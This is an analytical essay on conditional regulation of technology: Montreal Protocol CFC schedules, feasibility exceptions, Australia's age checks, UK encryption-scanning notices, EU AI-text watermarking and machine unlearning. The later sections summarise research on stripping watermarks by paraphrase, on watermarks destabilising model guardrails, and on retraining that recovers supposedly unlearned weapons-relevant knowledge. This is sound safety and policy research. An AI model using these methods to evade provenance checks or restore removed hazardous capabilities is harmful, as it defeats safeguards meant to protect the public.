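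The treaty also set up a standing technical panel. It required the parties to reassess the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene experts at least a year before each assessment. The parties could then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, and the vote bound every party without a new ratification.

| Meeting | Cuts in developed countries' CFC consumption, from the 1986 level |
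|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

The people who know whether a substitute works usually have jobs at firms that make or use one, so panel members may play down options that would hurt their employers. The Protocol's panels, which left the decisions to governments, reduced this risk by including engineers from companies that bought CFCs but didn't make them. An electronics firm that cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent had no reason to defend the solvent once it found that it could use water-based cleaners or skip the cleaning.

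The Montreal Protocol's schedule for CFCs only got stricter, because substitutes kept becoming available. It is therefore good evidence that a conditional rule can tighten quickly when technology improves, but the CFC schedule is little evidence of how well such a rule relaxes when a technology fails.

### Why an exception can reward a firm for not trying

From 1992 the parties could permit continued production for "essential" uses, even under the complete ban. An essential use had to be necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and it had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. A government had to nominate the use, the technical panel reviewed the nomination, and the parties as a whole approved a quantity for a given year.

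A feasibility exception excuses people from a rule to the extent that compliance is not technically possible. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content contains one. Such a clause spares people from punishment for failing to do the impossible, but it can also discourage them from looking for ways to comply.

Suppose a company can spend 5 on research that has a 0.6 chance of producing a working safeguard, which would then cost 50 to install. Doing the research costs the company 5 + 0.6 × 50 = 35 on average. If it skips the research, it pays nothing and can truthfully report that it knows of no feasible method, so its cheapest option is to stay ignorant.

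A duty to report efforts helps if companies are fined for sham efforts. If a real effort costs 35, the fine is 100 and the probability of being caught is *d*, the expected fine for not trying is 100*d*, so the company does better to try once *d* exceeds 0.35. A fine of 30 would be too small even if detection were certain. Independent tests make detection more likely. They may also reveal that a competitor has a method that works, and the company could then no longer claim that the safeguard is infeasible.

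Placing the burden of proof on the company, as the Clean Air Act did, means the company no longer gains by staying silent, but it is harsher on a small company that made an honest effort and kept poor records. A regulator can soften this by publishing what evidence it will accept.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed exemptions from their ban on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, but developed countries seeking one had to show that they had research programmes to develop alternatives. When the ban took effect in 2005, the parties still let the United States use more than a third of what it had consumed in 1991, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Growers had a strong incentive to report that the alternatives failed in their fields. But the permitted amounts shrank year by year, and the last American exemptions for growers ended in 2016.

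A suspension clause is safer than an open-ended exception because the duty returns on a fixed date without anyone having to act. The Clean Air Act's clause allowed a delay of one year. Companies can abuse suspension clauses by applying repeatedly, or by asking the legislature for more time when the regulator refuses. The yearly approvals under the Montreal Protocol had a similar weakness, but at each renewal the applicant had to make its case again to people who had heard the previous one.

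### Trying age checks before the duty starts

A legislature can also arrange a trial before a duty takes effect. In November 2024 the Australian parliament passed a law requiring certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so. The government had already commissioned a trial of age-checking technology, and the law required the duty to start within a year of royal assent.

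The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, led the trial and examined more than 60 products from 48 suppliers. Its final report, released by the government around the start of September 2025, concluded that age checks could be private, efficient and effective, but no single method suited every situation. Software that estimates age from a face was least accurate close to the cut-off, wrongly turning away about 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds. It was also less accurate for some groups, including people with darker skin. The testers worried that some suppliers were building ways for the police to retrace a user's checks, which would mean keeping data that no regulator had asked for.

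The trial informed the duty but could not stop it, because parliament had already fixed the latest starting date. A bad result could have changed the regulator's guidance or persuaded parliament to legislate again. If the duty had to wait for the trial, the companies that must comply would have a reason to prolong the trial, as the carmakers did under California's two-device rule. Australia avoided that delay but accepted the risk that the duty would start before any of the technology worked well. A trial can also make a technology look better than it is, because suppliers choose which products to submit and a volunteer has less reason to cheat than a 14-year-old who wants to see her friends' posts.

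The rule took effect on 10 December 2025, initially for ten platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, more than two for every Australian aged between 10 and 16. The figure does not measure how many children kept an undetected account or opened a new one.

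Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, studied the Australian experience because the British government plans a similar ban. According to MLex's *UK social media ban faces technical, enforcement challenges, Ofcom says* (2026), Ofcom questioned how effective some services' age-inference tools, which guess a user's age from behaviour and account history, were in Australia. In *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (2026), Griffiths told the government on Ofcom's behalf that checks at 16 should be technically feasible, though with fewer methods than at 18. A credit card, for example, can show that its holder is an adult but not whether a child is 15 or 16. He promised a full technical assessment by the end of October 2026.

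### Encrypted messages and the question of who decides

Every device so far depends on someone's judgement about whether a safeguard is feasible. Britain has been arguing since 2023 about who should make that judgement. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Ofcom may instead order the service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain such technology, which is a small technology-forcing mandate addressed to one company.

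After the services threatened to leave Britain, a minister, Lord Parkinson, tried to reassure them in September 2023. He told the House of Lords that "a notice can only be issued where technically feasible", as Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk* reported. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that he had earlier written to the Lords that companies had already developed such technology, and that Ofcom would decide what was feasible.

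The sections of the Act that create the power contain no test of technical feasibility. The closest they come is requiring Ofcom to consider how advanced a technology is when it sets deadlines for developing it. The minister's assurance gained firmer support only in May 2026, when Ofcom promised in published guidance to assess feasibility in every case, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026). Ofcom must have regard to its own guidance but can revise it.

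Parliament added procedural protections. Ofcom must obtain a report from a "skilled person", warn the company, and let it respond with evidence. It must also weigh factors including the risk of harm, the effect on privacy and free expression, and whether something less intrusive would work. Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill* reported that campaigners found the expert report too weak a safeguard. Ofcom also appoints the expert. The protections are weaker when Ofcom orders a company to develop technology, because the factors it must particularly consider then exclude privacy, free expression and less intrusive measures. Presumably the drafters thought that nobody can assess how intrusive a tool is before it exists. But a company ordered to spend years building the tool might reasonably want those questions settled before it starts.

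Ofcom has moved slowly. It consulted from December 2024 to March 2025 on accuracy standards and on how it would use the power, and the government published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), in September 2026. In November Ofcom said that the Act gave it no power to regulate devices, so it could not make companies scan people's phones before encryption. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom left open whether a section 121 notice might lead to such scanning, and that it had not announced the accreditation of any tool.

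Accreditation determines whose evidence counts. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, compared an audit of a developer's tool with an audit followed by independent performance tests. Testing would give independent evidence of how well a tool performs, but testers would need lawful, secure access to abuse images.

| | Audit only | Audit and independent tests |
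|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Yearly cost afterwards | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Ofcom chose audits and rejected mandatory independent tests, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The price difference between the two is small compared with the harm of wrongly scanning millions of private conversations, though there are legal obstacles to holding child abuse images. PUBLIC expected the scheme to take six to 14 months to establish and each accreditation to take another four to nine months. If that period started with the accuracy standards in September 2026, the first accredited tool would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

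An accredited tool may also be accurate but unusable. Accuracy standards measure how well software recognises abuse material it can access, whereas the dispute over encryption is about whether software can access that material without weakening security for everyone. Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses* also records a concern that an outside developer may be unable to test its tool on the service where it will run. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach human rights law. If that is right, a notice would be unlawful even if the scanning were proven to work.

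The last device is the expiry date. A notice to use accredited technology, for example, can impose requirements for at most 36 months. Unlike a rule with only a review date, a rule with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts. This protects companies from obsolete duties, but it also lets opponents win by stalling and gives companies little reason to invest in complying well with a rule that may soon lapse. Regulators can also abuse an expiry date by renewing the rule automatically. Before a notice expires, Ofcom must review how far the company used the technology and how effective it was, but it may then issue another notice without a new expert report or a new warning.

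A company that disagrees can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which applies the principles of judicial review. The judges decide whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, not whether the technology works. In Australia, a platform pays a penalty only if the regulator persuades the Federal Court that the platform failed to take reasonable steps. This gives a company with good evidence a better chance to use it, but also lets a company with bad evidence delay the outcome for longer.

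## Detecting AI-generated content: what was known before the mandate

Every conditional rule relies on somebody to judge whether a safeguard works, often before anyone has used it widely. Marking AI-generated text is a good test of how well people can make that judgment. Researchers argued over its limits for more than three years before the EU made it compulsory in August 2026, and companies have since published some results from their own systems. Text is the hardest medium to mark. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that a digital image contains noise the eye ignores, where a mark can be hidden, whereas a reader can notice almost any change to a sentence.

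### Two ways to recognise machine text

Detectors such as the commercial program Pangram look for the stylistic habits of AI models. Developers train them on human and machine writing to estimate which a new text resembles. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives a fondness for the word "quietly" as an example of a habit they may pick up. A style detector works without the help of the model's developer, but some people write that way too, and each new model has somewhat different habits. OpenAI released a style detector in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The company shelved it the same year, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. Human examiners have also missed AI writing. According to the think tank CEPA, University of Reading researchers submitted fully AI-written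 answers to real exams, and 94% went undetected.

Checking for a watermark requires the company's help. The company builds a hidden pattern into the text as the model writes it, and whoever holds the secret key can test for the pattern. Anthropic says that testing with its key can show how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since it could have come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

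Both kinds of detector can make mistakes, so how reliable a flag is depends on how common machine text is. Suppose a publisher checks 10,000 texts, 1,000 of them machine-written.

| Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 30% | 1% | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 26% | 9% | 260 | 810 | 24% |

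The detector that catches 30% of AI-generated text wrongly flags no more human writers than the one that catches 90%, but its flags are less likely to be correct. In the bottom row, which uses OpenAI's figures for its 2023 detector, three in four flags are wrong.

### How a statistical watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number decides between them. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the next word could as well be "overcast" as "grey". In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random number with one that only looks random. His method has four steps:

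1. The model assigns its probabilities, say 0.6 to "overcast" and 0.4 to "grey".
2. A program combines the secret key with the last few words to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The same key and words always give the same numbers. Say they are 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey".
3. The program raises each *r* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the word's probability, and picks the word with the largest result. Here "overcast" gets 0.31 and "grey" gets 0.57, so the model writes "grey".
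4. To test a text later, a detector with the key recomputes *r* for every word in it and averages the quantity −ln(1 − *r*). Human writing averages 1, because the writer's choices have nothing to do with the key. Marked writing averages more, because the chosen words tend to have a high *r*. "Grey" scores 1.61.

The formula in the third step preserves the model's probabilities. The quantity −ln(*r*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate *p*, and the largest result in step three corresponds to the shortest wait. Among independent waits, the chance that a particular one ends first is proportional to its rate, so "grey" is still chosen 40% of the time over many different contexts.

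The watermark is weaker when the model's next word is more predictable. A word to which the model gave a probability of one quarter has an average score of 2.08, a word with a probability of one half averages 1.5, and a word the model was certain to write averages exactly 1, the same as a human's word. Anthropic's example of a certain word is "Mathematica" after "Principia" in the title of Newton's book. Computer code and short factual answers contain many such words.

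Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it chooses each word through a tournament between candidates. In the simplest version, the model draws two words and the key gives each possible word a score of 0 or 1. The word with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With the scores reversed, "grey" wins only if both draws are "grey", a probability of 0.16. With equal scores, its probability stays at 0.4. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the average probability is still 0.4. Further rounds with fresh scores strengthen the watermark.

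Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that testing a text for this mark is a standard statistics problem. In human writing each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average over *m* rounds and *n* tokens is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4*mn*)). With 30 rounds and 200 tokens, a detector that tolerates 1% false alarms should flag any text averaging above 0.515. At 400 tokens the threshold falls to 0.511, so the detector can pick up a fainter mark.

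Some schemes alter the model's word probabilities, using a key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured words and making the favoured ones more likely. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that such schemes reduce quality modestly but measurably. SynthID-Text also has a mode that distorts the text slightly to strengthen the signal.

### The argument over what was possible

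In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. If 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts have some feature, and no other feature separates them better, TV is 0.2. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

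A detector that wrongly flags a fraction *x* of human texts can catch at most *x* + TV of the machine texts. With TV at 0.2 and 1% false alarms, it catches at most 21%. Averaging this ceiling over all false-alarm rates, and capping it at 100%, gives a bound on the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

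A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A total variation distance (TV) of 0.2 between human and AI text gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is far too low to base an accusation on. As models learn to write more like people, TV should fall, making detection less accurate.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose the 60% and 40% describe single sentences, and a detector flags a text when more than half its sentences have the feature. With 30 independent sentences, it wrongly flags about 10% of human texts and misses about 18% of machine ones. With 100, both errors fall to 2% or 3%. The pessimists' formula is correct, but its conclusion depends on the TV for a passage of a given length, which nobody can measure directly. A weak point of the reply is that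 a writer's sentences are not independent. The length needed also rises with the inverse square of the gap between machine and human sentences. If rewording shrinks that gap from 0.2 to 0.05, a detector needs about 16 times as much text.

The bound limits detection less when text is watermarked. To someone with the key, marked text differs sharply from human text even if it reads naturally, so the relevant TV is large. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues anticipated this and also tested watermarks. They found that automatic rewording greatly weakened every kind of detector they tried.

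Zhang, Edelman and colleagues made the most general case against watermarks in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023). They define a strong watermark as one that nobody can remove without noticeably damaging the text, and prove that such watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that an attacker can tell whether an altered text is still a good answer to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make changes that often preserve quality, and that a series of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other in a reasonable time. The proof holds even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the watermarking method. The team also removed the watermarks of several published schemes with little loss of quality.

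The premise about judging quality is easy to accept for a school essay but doubtful for a legal opinion or a long technical report, where telling a good version from a subtly wrong one may take as much skill as writing it. Better AI models make that judgement easier every year, so this doubt is likely to shrink. The premise about reaching any other good answer is harder to check, because nobody can map all the good answers to a request. The theorem also does not cover people who make little or no effort to remove the mark, which probably includes most students and office workers.

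### Marks that survive editing are easier to forge

By early 2026 the dispute had largely shifted from theory to the practical question of which edits a mark survives. Nemecek and colleagues, summarising the published tests, report that light editing leaves most of the signal in place, while paraphrase and translation reduce it substantially. This finding contradicts both complaints users made in August 2026, that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it and that it was sinister because nobody could.

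A watermark's ability to survive edits can also be a drawback. If it persists when someone changes a few words, it persists even when those changes reverse the meaning, so an attacker can make a harmless answer abusive and leave the company's watermark on it. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) lists this problem among the conflicts that make a watermark policy hard to choose, along with the conflict between easy detection and good prose.

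The European Commission knew of these limits before the duty applied. It had commissioned *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study completed in January 2026 that assessed five families of method, including watermarks, signed metadata, logs and style detection. Puccetti found that no single family met all the requirements of the AI Act. Methods that survive heavy editing can be forged, while a digital signature cannot be forged but is easy to remove. Combining a watermark with a signature helps but does not fully solve the problem, because someone can remove the signature and then alter the text. Puccetti nevertheless concluded that current techniques were effective, robust and reliable apart from a few weaknesses, though his findings support a less favorable conclusion, at least on robustness.

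In a blunter forecast in July 2026, Goedecke argued that a text watermark consists of word choices, so new wording will always remove it, and that the Act's demand for interoperable detection conflicts with the secrecy watermarks need. Six weeks later, Anthropic agreed that a complete rewrite would erase its watermark. The conflict with secrecy was less severe than Goedecke feared, because a shared service can pass a text to each company's detector without anyone revealing a key.

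### Article 50(2) and its code of practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", a feasibility exception like those discussed earlier. The article also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing but, as Puccetti points out, does not define assistance.

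On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out practical ways to comply with the article. Signing is voluntary. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), companies may comply in other ways, and signing does not guarantee compliance. For most media the code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the duty covers only texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Signatories must provide a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) notes that they also commit to testing their marking and detection before putting a system on the market.

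The drafters had to judge feasibility in advance on several points. They left the detection of unmarked AI content optional because they considered the methods too immature to meet the Act's standards. They postponed interoperable watermark detection to 2 February 2027. They also set the 200-token threshold, below which a text is too short for a mark to work. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, published an argument that the drafters had dismissed the detection of unmarked content too early. That criticism has some force, because a deliberate deceiver can use a system that adds no mark, leaving a style detector as the only tool.

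The duty applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to make systems already on the market comply. Ball (2026) observed in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots people had used that summer were among these systems.

### What the companies deployed

About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The three companies with the best-documented text watermarks chose different arrangements.

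| Company | Text that carries a mark | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for the deployed system, as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | All output of Claude models launched since 2 August 2026, worldwide, and of some older models | Eligible bodies such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026; optional elsewhere for customers who build on its models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

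Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text and marks text everywhere because it has no durable way of limiting the mark to Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a passage may carry no detectable mark if it is very short or has been heavily edited, paraphrased or translated. A detected mark shows only that Claude may have processed the text, which could mean proofreading or summarising somebody else's work.

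OpenAI, which named its method textGrain, has published more figures than its rivals. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target of 1% false alarms, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, detection fell to 17%. In the publisher's pile of 10,000 texts, a detector that caught 17% with 1% false alarms would produce 170 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. These figures also suggest that the code's threshold is optimistic, since the detector misses about one in five unedited 200-token passages even on a favourable subject.

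Many users objected that a watermark would make the writing worse. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference, but only Google has seen the underlying data. Nemecek and colleagues could not examine any company's deployed system, so they ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models whose weights anyone can download. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On programming tasks, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. Detection on code was close to chance, so watermarking code seems to add a small risk for almost no benefit.

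In September 2026, *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) reported research showing another side effect, that a watermark can change a model's behaviour and make it less secure. Guardrails are the protections that keep a model from complying with harmful requests. A possible reason is that watermarks preserve a model's probabilities only on average. With one fixed key, the same prompt is processed with the same numbers each time, so a model that would normally refuse a request in 95 attempts out of 100 might refuse it nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the wording. Developers can reduce this effect by varying the seed. Only the companies can now test whether their live systems have this problem, and they have good reason to, since a duty meant to reduce deception should not make models easier to misuse.

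### Detectors that few people can use

*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026, the day the transition ended, that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

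Detection works better for images, but still not well. The news outlet Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, examined 13 large providers of image, video and audio tools after the EU duty and a similar Californian law took effect. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised every image its own generator had made. EBU Spotlight, a service of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that Meta's detector may miss an image after heavy cropping, and cropping is among the most common edits people make before sharing pictures.

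Companies have reasons to restrict access to text detectors. OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms. Public access would also let evaders check whether they had succeeded, which makes the mark less robust. The code allows for this by permitting staggered access for plain text only, while requiring public access for photographs, video and audio. Verfassungsblog's contributor thinks the code should do the reverse, because determined deceivers have most to gain from realistic images and recordings.

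Even with generous access to detectors, people would have too many to check. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that all run the same open model, each marking its output with its own key. A reader would have to run one suspicious post through 100 detectors. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and the errors are independent, at least one of the 100 will flag a human text 63% of the time. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about one human text in 10,000, and would then need passages at least twice as long to catch the same share of marked text.

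A single shared key would avoid this but would be dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could remove marks from machine text or add them to human text. According to Freshfields, the code's alternatives for February 2027 are to adopt a standard interface that forwards each query to the right detector, add a readable signpost to the content naming its detector, run a joint detection service, or offer something equivalent. Hof doubts that providers will cooperate in this way without institutions to organise it. Each host of an open model also decides whether to switch on its watermark, and Hof thinks there are probably hundreds of these hosts.

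### What a mark can be used to prove

Civil-liberties objections mostly concern how people will interpret a positive result. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark reduces many different uses of AI to a single yes or no. He expects people hostile to all AI use to accuse writers who only asked for help with checking or editing. CEPA's commentary similarly argues that a mark cannot distinguish a student who had an AI write an essay from one who had it improve the English. OpenAI withheld a text watermark it had built by 2024 partly because it feared that the burden would fall unevenly on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools.

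Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, adds that Anthropic marks grammar corrections although the Act exempts them, while the Act lets a publisher run an entirely AI-written article without a label if a named person takes editorial responsibility. The complaint about grammar is somewhat overstated, because when Claude only fixes commas, nearly every word is the writer's own and the mark has almost nothing to attach to. The complaint is sound for translation, where Claude chooses every word, and for heavier polishing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that cleaning up a human draft might leave an AI signature on it.

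Privacy claims are harder for outsiders to verify. Anthropic states that its watermark carries no identifying information, and Nemecek and colleagues agree that the published method contains none. But a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key matched, and outsiders could not tell that it was doing so. An audit of the keys would settle the question, but no institution exists yet to carry one out. Meanwhile, unverified claims have spread. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing the watermark had collected more than 10,000 bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

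### What the duty changed and what remains to be measured

The law got watermarks into use. OpenAI had the technology by 2024 but withheld it, and when it released a text watermark, it made marking the default only in the EU. Anthropic gives compliance as its reason for watermarking. Google, by contrast, began marking Gemini's text two years before the law required it.

There is much less sign that the law has improved the technology. Anthropic adopted a method from 2024. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but has not published the comparison. Both companies admit that their methods are weak on short, predictable or reworded text, and researchers had identified these weaknesses by 2024. The Act's feasibility clause gives companies little reason to go further, since each can point out that its rivals have the same weaknesses. The recording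 industry's watermark of 2000 also lacked robustness, and researchers broke it within weeks.

On this evidence, experts could predict well in advance which texts a watermark would fail on, but not how often it would fail. Theory could not have supplied the detection rates of 80% for short passages and 17% after moderate editing, which came from building and testing a detector. Theory was also little help in predicting whether companies would open their detectors or cooperate on a shared one. Their decisions have so far limited the public's use of watermarks as much as the statistical weaknesses have.

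Tests that nobody outside the companies can yet run could settle much of what remains uncertain. Nemecek and colleagues ask for pairs of outputs from the same model with and without the watermark, disclosure of how each company has configured its system, accredited audits, a common test protocol and interoperable detection. A useful protocol would state the length, language and subject of each passage, how much it had been edited, and the false-alarm rate on human writing, including writing in a second language. Detectors that report a confidence score instead of a yes or no would let testers measure how quickly the signal decays. Such tests would also show whether the drafters, who had to guess, set the code's 200-token threshold correctly.

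## Removing knowledge from trained models: what tests can and cannot show

Machine unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, so testers have to check that something is absent, whereas a watermark detector with the right key looks for something that is present. A model's knowledge is spread across its billions of weights, and nobody knows how to find one fact among them and delete it like a row in a database.

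### Three demands with one name

People want unlearning for very different reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people make a company erase their personal data. Researchers often assume this right extends to models trained on the data, though how it applies is still in dispute. Authors and artists want models to stop reproducing their work. Biosecurity specialists want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and they worry most about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company can put filters around a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off and train it further.

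*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Neither guarantees the other, and even the most thorough form of removal, training a new model without the data, does not fully achieve suppression.

| Demand | What must be true afterwards | Does retraining without the data achieve it? |
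|---|---|---|
| Erase a person's data | The person's records had no influence on the weights | Yes, if the company finds every record |
| Stop copying a protected work | Outputs are not substantially similar to the work | Not reliably |
| Withhold dangerous knowledge | The model cannot help build a weapon, even after someone trains it further | In part |

Copyrighted characters are hard to keep out of a model. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data contained no unlicensed Disney drawings. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of him. Dangerous knowledge is even harder to separate out. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, and few people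 would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) considers privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the information to be removed consists of specific, identifiable records. Controlling what a model can do is much harder, since the model may rebuild a forgotten skill from harmless knowledge it kept. A company that says unlearning works for customer records and a biosecurity official who says it fails for knowledge about pathogens can therefore both be right.

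### Ways to make a model forget

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard", a term Bogen and colleagues keep in quotation marks because of cases like CommonCanvas. Retraining a large model is also extremely expensive, and California gives companies only 45 days, extendable to 90, to answer a deletion request. Some training procedures reduce the cost by limiting how much of a model must be retrained, but developers have to adopt them before training the original model.

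Cheaper methods adjust a finished model. Training normally lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. To make it forget, developers can raise the loss on unwanted text while holding it down on everything else, by minimising

−(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep).

A larger α protects more of the model's other abilities. In another method, representation misdirection, developers train the model so that hazardous text produces internal activity close to noise, and they penalise any change in how the model processes ordinary text.

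Other methods leave the weights unchanged and add an instruction or a filter. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), these methods only mask information and so do not satisfy the GDPR. An auditor who holds the weights can delete the instruction and get the information back.

Developers can also filter unwanted documents out of the data before training, though they have to choose between missing some dangerous text and discarding some useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes afterward. A company could then keep the full version for trusted users and release the version without those weights.

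### What brief retraining brings back

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, computer security and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need and cost more than $200,000 to write. The team tested an early form of representation misdirection on a model with seven billion weights. The model's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The method also unintentionally removed much introductory virology.

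The team then tried to get the knowledge back. Before unlearning, an automated attack on a larger model extracted the answers to two sample questions in under 50 steps. After unlearning, the attack produced only gibberish, even after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. The team took this as evidence that unlearning can withstand attack.

Seven months later, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced a harder test, meant to distinguish knowledge that is absent from knowledge that is only hidden. Its strict definition requires that the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), carry no information about the answer, *Y* (*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0). For example, if a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the true year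 been 1949.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They chose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the other 157. The retraining could not have taught the model those 157 answers, so any score above chance must have come from knowledge still in the weights. They divided the model's score by the score of the original model after the same retraining. For knowledge from ordinary training, the result was at least 88% for every method they tried. Retraining also restored most of the lost score in the model that Li and colleagues had released. It still brought back most of the forgotten dates even after unlearning strong enough to cut the model's score to 25% on knowledge it was supposed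 to keep.

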